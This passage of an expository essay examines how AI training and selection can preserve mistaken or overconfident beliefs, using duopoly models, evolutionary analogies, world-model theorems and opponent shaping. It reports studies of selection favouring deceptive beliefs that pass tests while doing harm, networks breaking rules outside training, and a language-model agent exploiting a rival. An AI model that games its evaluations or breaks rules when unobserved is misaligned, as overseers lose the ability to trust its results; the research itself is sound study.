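Agents in the economic models are either born with a bias or infer one from their own results, whereas a language model gets its first beliefs by predicting text. Before it has completed any tasks, its only evidence about what it can do is what people have written, mostly about themselves or about earlier systems. Reinforcement learning starts from those beliefs. As the example of the careless attempts showed, when two behaviours are equally rewarded, training can favour whichever was more common at the start.

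Designers can also ask a system for its estimate and score it against what happened, which a market cannot do. Training can then penalise errors that selection on outcomes alone would not.

Fitness in the duopoly is real profit, whereas a training reward is only a measurement of how well a system performs, made by a test, a rater or a reward model. Training can therefore favour a mistaken belief without any opponent or strategic effect, if the belief leads to behaviour that scores well but works badly. This may be the easiest way for AI training to favour an error, and it has no equivalent in Heifetz and Spiegel's model.

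Another difference is that firms in the models compete in the same market from start to finish, whereas developers train an AI system on one set of tasks and customers give it others once it is deployed. In a small example of what can go wrong, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters on the answers of two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions correctly if they are labelled A and refuses if they are labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. At first the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers, but only on questions labelled A, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, even though the questions were identical apart from the label.

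The researchers got a similar result with dates. A model that mostly refused questions labelled with years after 2024 learned to answer those labelled 2025 when it was trained on them, and then those labelled 2026. Its accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. The researchers had built these failures in, so the experiments don't show how often such failures arise on their own. They do show that training can select a policy for its reward on the tasks covered without constraining how it behaves on others. Similarly, a model that judges its abilities well on programming tests but badly in a legal dispute could get through training with the mistaken belief intact, because nothing would test that belief until a customer relied on it.

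### Selection on test results: Eicher's simulation

Two simulation studies published in 2026 apply evolutionary models to AI directly. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studies selection by an imperfect test. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has an alignment signal, which measures how good it makes the model look on the test, and a true value, which measures how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief that looks good but does harm counts as deceptive. Models with better test scores leave more copies in the next generation, and true value has no effect on reproduction.

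The result depends mainly on how closely a belief's test score correlates with its true value. If the two are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the outset, and selection raises this to about 35%. If they are perfectly correlated, no beliefs are deceptive. Selecting more strongly for test scores sped up the process but hardly changed the final result, because copying alone introduced no new beliefs. Once Eicher added mutation, strong selection could act on new beliefs, and the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, while true value stayed slightly below zero.

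Eicher reports that, in a version with three clusters of beliefs, a deceptive cluster making up 10% of the pool led to a final population in which 32% of beliefs were deceptive. This comparison exaggerates the increase because the 32% figure includes every belief that looks good and does harm, including some from the neutral cluster that the 10% figure excludes.

Eicher also tried to improve the test. Making the signal track true value better over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Rewriting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value. Only combining both changes with mutation raised true value and cut deception (by 9 points) without lowering test scores.

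The "beliefs" in Eicher's model are good or bad rather than true or false, and none of them concerns its holder's effectiveness. They also work independently of one another, and their values are mostly fixed from the start, unlike anything in a neural network. But the point about measurement still applies to AI training. If raters reward confidence and confidence is only loosely related to being right, Eicher's model predicts that selection will keep a good deal of unjustified confidence, however strict it is.

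### Selection under shared risk: the socialization model

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) looks at dispositions, in particular whether an agent completes its task or obeys a rule when it can't do both. In the paper's model, selection favours behaviour that looks like a mistaken belief, even without an opponent.

One thought experiment involves a population of copies of one agent, called a lineage. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. All copies face the same conditions in a given generation. Those that took the rewarded action leave m copies each, and the rest leave none. A copy that always completes the task has the best chance of being rewarded, 80%. But a lineage in which every copy does this dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule, after five generations on average.

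If a share f of the copies completes the task, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

which is highest when f is 0.8. Each copy is then rewarded only 68% of the time, yet the lineage grows faster than any other. With m = 2 it grows by about 21% per generation, while a lineage that divides its copies equally doesn't grow at all.

At any moment a fifth of the copies are obeying the rule. An agent that cared only about its own chance of reward would do this only if it thought completing the task was less than 50% likely to be rewarded, so their behaviour implies a false belief. Selection favours it because all the copies share the same risk. In the duopoly, fitness was an average over many separate matches, so one bad match couldn't wipe out a type. If each copy here also faced its own independent draw, always completing the task would be best. If the draw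 is common to all copies half the time, it is best for 88% of them to complete it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't seem to produce this kind of hedging. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in an environment with 144 situations, each with its own reward frequencies. Some networks learned to predict which action would be rewarded. Others used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes an agent more likely to repeat rewarded actions. After 20,000 generations, the best prediction network, which kept retraining on its whole history, almost matched the reward frequencies. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always choosing the action that was rewarded more often, which is best for a single copy. A lineage that followed them would shrink by a factor of about three per generation relative to the ideal lineage.

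The two kinds of network also behaved differently in situations they had not been trained on. The researchers took cases in which breaking the rule was never rewarded and made the task twice as valuable as anything in training. The prediction networks that received only the stakes as input broke the rule 8 or 9% of the time, and the REINFORCE networks broke it 69 or 83%, depending on whether they had retrained on past experience. The REINFORCE networks had always kept the rule within the range of stakes they had trained on. This small demonstration shows how reward can produce the right actions in training without testing what the network would do outside it.

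Later training can also undo what an agent has learned. In the mathematical model, an agent that has met 1,000 situations in which following the rule was rewarded needs another 1,000 in which only completing the task is rewarded before it completes the task at least half the time. It is likely to break the rule for the first time after only about 37 of these.

Much of this depends on the assumption that an unrewarded copy leaves no descendants. If it can leave some, always taking the same action can be best. The model also leaves out agents that manipulate their evaluators, and Brennan and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested whether language models behave like their small networks. Selection among finished models does involve shared risk, though, because a single scandal can lead a company to withdraw every copy of a system.

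### The dispute over the evolutionary analogy

People who compare AI with evolution have mostly argued about goals. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, Hendrycks expected competition among developers to produce selfish AI.

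In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but think this shows very little, because dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, so the result of selection depends on who is selecting and what they want. AI development is even less like natural evolution than dog breeding is. Engineers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small random ones, and they borrow ideas from rival systems, so there are no separate lines of descent.

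Boudry and Friederich acknowledge limits to their argument. A domesticated animal can still be dangerous, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Market competition can also have results that no company intended. They agree that Hendrycks's fears would apply if AI systems began to copy themselves without human control, or "go feral".

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, makes the strongest case for taking evolution seriously as a guide to AI. The pessimist argues that human evolution is the only known example of an optimisation process that produced general intelligence, and that it selected for passing on genes without creating creatures who care about doing so. Deliberate breeding can also produce unintended traits. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that stopped their neighbours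 from laying.

The optimist replies that surprises like these come from careless choices about what to reward. Evolution selected genes only by whether they survived, so many different drives could succeed, whereas developers can specify the desired output for billions of examples. The optimist adds that reinforcement learning usually makes modest changes to a language model that has already learned from human writing, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

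For mistaken beliefs, breeding is a better analogy for current training than evolution in the wild, but it is less reassuring than it is for aggression. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder notices a dog that bites, but a developer who looks only at results won't notice that a model assigns 99% probability to a claim that warrants 70%, if it acts the same either way. The optimist's point about detailed supervision applies only where developers supervise the model's probability estimates as well as its answers. The hens are a real example of selection in a small group rewarding harm to rivals.

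The argument has continued in 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They think systems capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes their paper as a challenge to his and Friederich's view. He has published a reply in the same journal, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have responded.

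Which of the two scenarios comes about also matters for beliefs. In an ecosystem, an agent's survival would depend on its dealings with other agents, which could learn to recognise its biases and adjust to them. The duopoly model would then describe such agents much better than it describes a network that solves mathematics problems alone.

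## When success requires accurate beliefs and when one error offsets another

An AI system that works alone gets no strategic benefit from a mistaken belief, but it may be able to hold many such beliefs and still succeed at its tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that there is a limit to this. An agent that does well at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, even if nobody trained it to build one. The theorem makes these assumptions:

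- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and it stays the same over time.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent takes a goal as an instruction and chooses its actions without randomising. A goal can be a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one.
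- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was trained or designed, and the agent need not be rational in the economists' sense. If p is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, someone who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can estimate p with an error of at most

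√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

| Goal depth | Maximum failure rate | Largest error if p is 50% | Largest error if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 90% | 22 points | 4.4 points |
| 101 | 10% | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10,001 | 90% | 2.2 points | 0.44 points |
| 10,001 | 10% | 0.75 points | 0.15 points |

Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must have a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. An agent with goals of depth 101 and a failure rate of 10% could act as though an event with a 1% chance never happens.

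### Reading the model from the agent's choices

In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door 20 times, and each push has a 70% chance of opening it. The robot can press a red button and then try to have the door open on at most k of the 20 pushes, or press a blue button and then try to have it open on more than k. The button it presses shows which result it is aiming for. A robot with an accurate model presses blue for every k up to 13 and switches to red at 14, which is 70% of 20.

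A robot with an own-effectiveness bias, which acts as though each push worked 90% of the time, would keep pressing blue until k reached 18. When k is 15, pressing blue gives it a 24% chance of success, while pressing red would give it 76%. Its failure rate is 69% on that goal and 96% when k is 17. A robot that has to do well on all these goals can't be this wrong about what its actions achieve.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents had learned to handle. Good average performance may therefore be enough to recover an accurate model, at least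 in an environment this simple.

The result does not hold for short-sighted agents. If an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, it can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about any particular probability. An agent picking between two switches needs to know only which is more likely to work, and the answer is the same whether their chances are 70% and 60% or 9% and 8%.

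The original proof also doesn't cover agents that randomise or that can't see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to both. For agents that randomise, the extended proof requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to choose its button would always get at least half the best possible chance of success, but nobody could learn anything about the door from its choices.

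Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot can aim either for the door to open several times in a row or for it to stay shut once. If each push works 70% of the time, three openings in a row have a 34% chance and four have a 24% chance, compared with 30% for staying shut once. An ideal robot therefore aims for three openings rather than for the door to stay shut, but wouldn't aim for four. Those two choices imply that the true chance of a push working is between 68.2% and 72.4%.

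The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After pressing its button, such an agent can do no better than move at random until it has by chance pushed the door often enough, so it needs to know only the odds, and it might achieve its goal without ever knowing it had. Cifuentes points out that the theorem depends on defining goals by what actually happens. If goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent that always saw the same thing could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

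### What the theorem leaves open

An agent can be wrong about anything that none of its goals depend on. If nobody ever asks the robot to do something involving the door, its success at other tasks gives no reason to think it understands the door. Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that agents able to adapt to enough changes must have learned what causes what. Their later theorem doesn't guarantee that agents have this causal knowledge.

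Richens and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish whether an agent uses its model to plan. It doesn't establish that the agent can report what its choices imply, either. The robot could press buttons as though each push worked 70% of the time and still answer 99% when asked how often a push works. The theorem concerns the beliefs about the environment that an agent's choices imply, so a system could meet all its conditions and still state badly calibrated estimates.

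The theorem doesn't conflict with the economists' results about visible beliefs, because it assumes an environment with fixed probabilities, where a door is no more likely to open for a robot that looks confident.

A variant of the theorem could help researchers detect an agent's bias about its own effectiveness. If an agent performs nearly optimally according to its own model, even a wrong one, the same method recovers that model. The overconfident robot's switch from blue to red at 18 would show that it believed the figure was 90%. Researchers could then compare this with the true figure without relying on what the robot said.

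### Models that are right where it matters

Most agents have far fewer goals than the theorem requires, and they can manage with a model that is wrong in places. Christopher Grimm, André Barreto, Satinder Singh and David Silver developed this idea in 2020 under the name of value equivalence. To plan, an agent repeatedly calculates

immediate reward + discount × average value of the next state

where the value of a state is the total reward it expects from there on, and the discount reduces the weight of later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and a given set of values, if it always gives the same answer to this calculation as the environment does.

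For example, a delivery van leaving a junction ends up in street A 50% of the time, street B 20% of the time and street C 30% of the time. The rest of the trip takes 10 minutes from A or B and 20 from C, so the average is 13 minutes. A planner that assigns probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% also gets 13 minutes. Its errors about A and B offset each other as long as the two streets are equally quick. If roadworks raise the time from B to 15 minutes, the true average becomes 14 minutes and the planner's estimate becomes 16.

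The more policies and values a model has to handle, the fewer wrong models are good enough, until only the true one is left. This agrees with the world-model theorem, in which an agent needs a more accurate model to pursue a wider range of goals. Google DeepMind's MuZero, the best-known system that plans with a partial model, mastered Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari games. Its developers trained the model to predict rewards, values and MuZero's own choice of moves, but not to reproduce the board or the screen. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, similarly argues that a world model need contain only information useful for prediction and decisions.

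Two errors can also cancel each other. Suppose that, before the roadworks, a planner believes the van ends up in C 15% of the time, which is too low, and that the trip from there takes 30 minutes, which is too high. It still gets the correct average of 13 minutes. If someone corrects only the 15%, the average rises to 16 minutes, so the planner becomes more accurate about the streets but less accurate about the journey time.

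### Overconfidence as a substitute for calculation

Some biologists and psychologists think human overconfidence similarly makes up for a limitation elsewhere. *The evolution of overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2011) presents the best-known model. Two individuals want a resource worth r, and each decides whether to claim it. If both do, they fight. Each loses c in the fight, and the stronger one gets the resource.

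| | Rival claims | Rival doesn't claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and is stronger | r − c | r |
| Claims and is weaker | −c | r |
| Doesn't claim | 0 | 0 |

Each individual overestimates the other's strength by ε half the time and underestimates it by ε the other half. Overconfident individuals also overestimate their own strength by k. Everyone claims the resource if they think they are stronger.

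If r is more than 1.5 times c, selection produces a population in which everyone overestimates their own strength by exactly ε. If r is less than a third of c, everyone underestimates it by ε. In between, the population can be a mixture of the two types, or unbiased if ε is small enough. When the errors are normally distributed, selection favours overconfidence if r/c is above about 0.7 and underconfidence if it is below. The favoured bias in either direction grows with uncertainty about rivals.

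Johnson and Fowler suggest that the resources people competed for during human evolution may have been valuable enough to favour overconfidence. But this is a guess about history, and their model would explain underconfidence equally well if fights had been very harmful.

Overconfidence worked as a commitment in Gannon and Zhang's contest, but it doesn't in this model because nobody can see anyone else's bias. It can win here only because the unbiased individuals use a bad decision rule, which ignores the size of the prize and the harm from fighting.

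Suppose everyone is overconfident by ε, and one of them meets a rival who seems slightly stronger than she really is. If her estimate of the rival is too low, the rival is much stronger, claims the resource and beats her. If it is too high, she is actually the stronger one, and the rival claims the resource half the time and gives way the other half. Counting the two directions of error as equally likely, claiming earns her an average of

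−c/2 + (r − c)/4 + r/4 = r/2 − 3c/4

which is positive when r is more than 1.5 times c. (In their supplement, Johnson and Fowler give r/4 − 3c/4 for this case, which would put the threshold at 3 and contradict their main result.) The table compares three ways of deciding in this situation when c is 1.

| | Prize of 2 | Prize of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, claims only if she thinks she is stronger | 0 | 0 |
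| Overconfident, with the same rule | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Unbiased, claims if the average payoff is positive | 0.25 | 0 |

With a prize of 2, the individual who calculates makes the same choice as the overconfident one and earns the same. If the prize shrinks, the one who calculates changes her choice immediately, while the overconfident one keeps claiming until selection changes the bias.

Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) argue in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that explanations like Johnson and Fowler's pay too little attention to the difference between cognitive biases and outcome biases. An outcome bias makes results worse than they could be, whereas a cognitive bias can be part of optimal behaviour. By that standard, the overconfidence in Johnson and Fowler's model is a cognitive bias that compensates for a poor decision rule, and a better rule would make it unnecessary.

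McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, had already made a similar argument about error management theory, a broader theory that explains many human biases by the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. If missing a fire is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a smoke alarm should go off whenever the chance of fire is above 1%. Nearly all its alarms might then be false, but that wouldn't mean anyone had misjudged the chance of a fire.

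McKay and Efferson conclude that one kind of error being worse than another justifies biased behaviour but not biased beliefs. An agent could behave the same way because it overestimates the danger, because it overestimates how much worse one error is, or because it judges both correctly and acts cautiously. A false belief is useful only if something prevents the agent from forming an accurate one or from acting sensibly on it.

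Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, reply that brains do face such obstacles. People often lack good information about probabilities and costs, and combining it takes effort and time. A bias may also have been easier to evolve, or the only improvement that small changes could produce. Johnson and colleagues accept that biased individuals in the overconfidence model behave like a fully informed rational actor with a particular attitude to risk, but they see an advantage in the bias because it lets individuals do equally well with much less information.

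A later study, *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020), suggests that making one error more harmful than another often doesn't distort beliefs very much. The study combined a model of social learning with a behavioural experiment. As expected, the difference in harm shifted people's choices towards the less harmful error. In the model, however, beliefs often moved in the correct direction unless the bias was strong.

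### Correcting one error at a time

Selection can also preserve a pair of offsetting errors even when a better combination exists. In *Systematic Errors and the Theory of Natural Selection*, Waldman (1994) calls such a pair a second-best adaptation and shows that it can be stable when organisms reproduce sexually. He suggests that this may be one reason people make systematic mistakes.

Suppose an animal that makes an effort of x has a real payoff of 10x − x²/2, which is highest when x is 10. The animal overestimates the return on each unit of effort by 4, but also dislikes each unit by 3 more than is warranted.

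| Overestimates each unit by | Excess dislike of each unit | Effort | Real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 49.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 45.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 42 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |

The animal with both errors does almost as well as one with neither, and removing just one error makes it do worse. If animals reproduced by copying themselves, those without errors would gain about 1% per generation and eventually replace the rest. But if they reproduce sexually and error-free animals are rare, an error-free animal nearly always mates with one that has both errors. If the young get each trait from either parent at random, only a quarter of them inherit neither error, and half inherit just one and do badly. In a population of stable size, the number of error-free animals roughly halves each generation.

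Neural networks don't reproduce sexually, and gradient training can change many weights at once, so it should be able to correct both errors together. But training on this payoff wouldn't do so. At an effort of 11, slightly less effort improves the payoff, so training reduces the overestimate and increases the dislike of effort at the same rate until both errors reach 3.5 and effort reaches 10. Training stops there because the payoff is the best possible, but the agent still overestimates the benefit of each unit of effort by 3.5.

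Training would correct the agent's overestimate only if some task depended on that belief but not on the agent's dislike of effort. For instance, if the agent also had to bet on how much it would produce, it would lose money until its belief became more accurate.

### When confidence improves performance

Sometimes a mistaken belief has a benefit that a better decision rule can't provide. In *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (2004), the economists Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite model people who do better at a task because they expect to do well. Their agent judges her chances from her record, but she can leave out some failures by attributing them to unusual circumstances. They find that some of this selective memory makes her better off, but too much leads her to attempt things she should have declined.

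Suppose a public speaker's chance of success is 40% plus a fifth of the chance she believes she has. If she believes it is 50%, she is right. A successful talk is worth 1, and preparing a talk takes effort of between 0 and 1 on the same scale, with every amount equally likely. She accepts an invitation if the effort is less than her estimated chance of success.

| Believed chance | Actual chance | Average payoff per invitation |
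|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.125 |
| 67% | 53% | 0.133 |
| 90% | 58% | 0.117 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.100 |

Moderate overconfidence raises her payoff by about 7%, but it also makes her accept some talks she would do better to decline. She can't get the same benefit by calculating more carefully, because an accurate belief makes her perform worse.

She would do better still, earning 0.18, if she felt certain of success while speaking but accepted invitations only when the cost was below her true chance of 60%. People may find it hard to stop the confidence they feel while performing from affecting their decisions. Developers might find this easier with an AI system, since they could use a separate model or prompt to decide which tasks to attempt. Compte and Postlewaite's model doesn't show whether confidence improves an AI system's work at all, which is an empirical question.

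### Altered rewards

Around 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg studied a similar question about goals in machine learning: whether an agent can do better at its designer's objective when it learns from a different reward. They searched through many possible rewards and scored each by how well agents that learned from it did on the designer's objective. In one simulation, the agent was an animal that could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Its score depended only on hunger, but agents did better if their reward also penalised thirst.

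Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed that altered rewards can make up for several common limitations, including an inability to plan far ahead. For example, if a chess beginner can see only three moves ahead and values only checkmate, almost every move looks the same to him, so he plays better if he also values capturing pieces. A player who could see to the end of every game would gain nothing from valuing captures, and might turn down a winning sacrifice because of it. An agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan can't do better than to pursue the real objective.

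The thirst penalty, like the conscience in the trust game, leads to the same choices as a false belief would. Here, the false belief is that being thirsty directly lowers the score.

Some altered rewards help a limited agent without misleading a more capable one. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a designer can give each state a number, called its potential, and reward the agent for moving to states with a higher potential, without changing which policy is best. This holds only if the agent loses the reward when it moves back to a lower potential, with an adjustment for discounting. Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Singh (2018) had agents learn their own additional reward during training, which improved their results on most of the tasks tested.

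### Optimism as an aid to exploration

Reinforcement learning has also long used mistaken beliefs. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 2. A learner that starts by estimating both at 0 and always picks the machine with the higher estimate may try the first, get 1 and never try the second. If it starts by estimating both at 5, its estimate for the first machine drops after one play, so it tries the second and then stays with it. Over 100 rounds, the learner that starts at 5 earns 199 and the one that starts at 0 earns 100. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning recommends optimistic starting values as a simple trick for problems that don't change over time.

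Similar optimism would have helped Fudenberg and Lanzani's buyer, who always bid 2 and never discovered that bidding 3 was better. Unlike her mistake, the learner's optimism leads the learner to evidence that corrects it. Because this optimism is temporary, it won't make the learner check again if the machines change later.

Later methods get the same benefit without a false estimate. The upper confidence bound rule, which Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer analysed in 2002, picks the option with the highest value of

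average result so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of tries and n is the number of tries of that option. Suppose a learner has tried one option 90 times, with an average of 0.6, and another 10 times, with an average of 0.5. The sums are 0.92 and 1.46, so it tries the second option next, even though its estimate for that option is lower. The optimism is in the rule for choosing, as in Johnson and Fowler's contest when the unbiased individual calculates her average payoff.

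Researchers have since applied the idea to much larger problems by giving agents an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In 2018, a team led by OpenAI researchers used such a bonus to train an agent that beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are rare, without showing it how people play. The bonus is another altered reward for a limited agent, and it shrinks as situations become familiar.

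### Whether offsetting errors shrink as agents improve

As agents become more capable, many offsetting errors should stop being useful. An agent that can work out the average payoff from a fight doesn't need overconfidence to make it claim the resource, and one that can plan far enough ahead doesn't need a penalty for thirst. If more capable agents also pursue longer and more varied goals, the world-model theorem implies that their models of what those goals depend on must become more accurate.

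However, selection may not remove an error that has lost its advantage, as in the effort example, where training perfected the balance between two errors. Such errors should shrink when agents face tasks where each one affects the outcome separately. A more capable system will probably face many such tasks involving facts about the world, because people use those facts for many purposes. But its estimate of its own chance of success may affect only a few decisions, such as whether to attempt a task or ask for help, so that estimate could remain wrong for much longer.

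The effect of capability also depends on how hard the task is. Developers tend to give better systems harder work, and a system at the edge of its abilities may be as uncertain as its predecessor was on easier problems. In Johnson and Fowler's model, selection favours a larger bias when uncertainty is greater. Even then, a capable system has little need for a false belief if it can take its uncertainty into account, as the upper confidence bound rule does. Confidence that directly improves performance, however, could remain useful no matter how well the system calculates.

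The duopoly optimist's advantage doesn't depend on any limitation of her own, and it could grow as other agents get better at recognising her bias.

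## AI agents that compete with one another

The duopoly optimist profits because her rival cuts back. Two AI agents could play the same game on behalf of two firms, but a bias would help one of them survive only if training or selection took the rival's response into account. With a = 60 and b = 1, a small increase in one agent's bias t raises its output by two thirds of the increase and lowers its rival's by one third. Per unit of added bias, its payoff changes by

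−2t/3 + x/3

where x is its own output. The first term is the direct effect: an optimist already produces too much, and each further unit loses it t. The second is the strategic effect, since the rival's cut raises the price on all x units. For a realist producing 20, the first term is zero and the second is 6.7. When both agents have a bias of 12 and produce 24, the terms are −8 and 8, so neither would gain from more optimism.

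### Two agents that learn at the same time

The simplest way to train competing agents leaves out the strategic effect. After each round, an agent moves towards whatever would have earned more against its rival's last action, as though the rival were going to repeat it. This leaves only the direct effect, which pushes both optimists and pessimists towards zero bias. Suppose two agents start with a bias of 12 and produce 24 each. The best output against 24 is 18, so both cut to 18. The best output against 18 is 21, so both then raise output to 21, and next they cut it to 19.5. Their outputs converge on 20, where each earns 400.

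This doesn't depend on the details of the algorithm. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider agents that minimise regret, which means that in the long run they do about as well as they would have by always taking the best single action against their rival's actual play. In duopolies like this one, the average output of any two such agents approaches the Nash equilibrium.

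This kind of training makes agents act like realists, but it may not correct their beliefs. An agent that overestimates *a* could still settle on 20 if it had also learned enough caution to offset the error.

### Learning to influence a rival

Some training methods, called opponent shaping, do count the strategic effect by training an agent to influence how its rival learns. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known one, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). It adds to each of the agent's updates an estimate of how the agent's action will change the rival's next update.

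In the duopoly, a rival that learns in the ordinary way eventually cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the agent adds. An agent that takes this into account produces 30, the rival settles on 15, and the agent earns 450. If both agents make the same calculation, each produces 24 and earns 288, the same as two optimists with a bias of 12. Neither agent overestimates a, so foresight can have the same effect as a false belief and can be just as bad for both agents.

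LOLA requires the rival's learning rule and accounts for only one future update. Later methods learn from experience over many of the rival's updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted them to a language model with about two billion parameters. Two copies of the model played simple games in episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, but the shaper updated only after every five, so its reward included the effects of what the ordinary learner had learned in the meantime.

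| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Ordinary learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken (each wants the other to swerve) | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies (one side's gain is the other's loss) | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt (both gain if both take a risk) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to keep the other copy cooperating and then gradually stopped. An ordinary learner given a summary of past play did not produce this result. The experiment used one small model and games with two moves, but it shows that the strategic effect can occur when language models are trained.

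### Choosing among finished agents

The strategic effect also matters when a developer or a market selects agents by their earnings after training. Each agent keeps its bias, its rivals adjust to that bias, and their adjustment affects its earnings. Heifetz and Spiegel's model then applies, and selection favours a bias of 12, although training the same agents side by side would have pushed their behaviour towards realism.

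A biased agent can benefit even if its rivals can't see the bias, but only if they have time to react. In the repeated duopoly, an optimist with a hidden bias of 12 earned 364 in the first round and 442 in the second, after its realist rival had cut output. Selection after one round would therefore eliminate the optimist, but selection after two would slightly favour it, because it averaged 403 per round and a realist in its place would have earned 400.

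*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament in which one negotiating agent had trained only on isolated negotiations. Its match rate collapsed when rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. An agent of the same design that had trained against rivals avoided this collapse, but did badly because the inputs it received in use differed from those in training. Good results against one set of rivals may therefore be a poor guide to results against another.

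### Firms that delegate to AI agents

A firm can make its agent biased by giving it a false number, without waiting for selection to produce the bias. Kolumbus and Nisan analyse this choice in a duopoly where each firm tells its learning agent what a unit costs to make. Multiplying their quantities and costs by 120 and their profits by 14,400 turns their example into the game with a = 60.

If a firm understates its cost by t, its agent acts as if it had a bias of t. If the other firm is truthful, the best understatement is 15, which earns 450. If both firms choose strategically, each understates its cost by 12 and earns 288, compared with 400 if both were truthful. These figures match those in Heifetz and Spiegel's model, although here nobody inherits a bias and neither agent can see the other's. The result only requires the rival agent to adapt to what it observes. Customers benefit because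 the firms produce a total of 48 units instead of 40.

Kolumbus and Nisan find that users often have an incentive to mislead their own agents, but that the results differ between games. In a variant of matching pennies, one user can raise her average payoff from 1/5 to 1/3 by understating what a win is worth to her. If both users choose their reports strategically, their equilibrium payoffs are the same as if both had told the truth, although some other pairs of false reports would leave both better off. In a companion paper on auctions, they find that users of learning agents gain by misreporting in second-price auctions, where truthful bidding is normally best, but not in first-price auctions.

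If the agent is a language model, the false number could be written into its instructions. If the firm published those instructions, rivals could respond from the first round, provided they trusted that the agent was running on them and that the firm couldn't secretly replace them. An agent's published reasoning is weaker evidence, because the reasoning a model writes may not reflect what drives its decisions.

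A firm's rivals may be able to predict some of its agent's behaviour if they know which model it uses. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that the tendency to collude on prices is a property of the model, and that models of roughly equal ability differ widely in strategic disposition. A competitor could therefore buy access to the same model and study its behaviour. A bias in a popular model would also affect many deals at once. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes this point about procurement, where automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they lacked the resources to negotiate with individually, spreading systematic errors along with the gains.

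### Committing openly instead

An agent that wants its rival to back down can also publicly commit to a strategy. If a firm runs a program that always produces 30, and its rival can read the program and trust that it will run, the rival's best reply is to produce 15. The firm then earns 450, and neither firm has a false belief.

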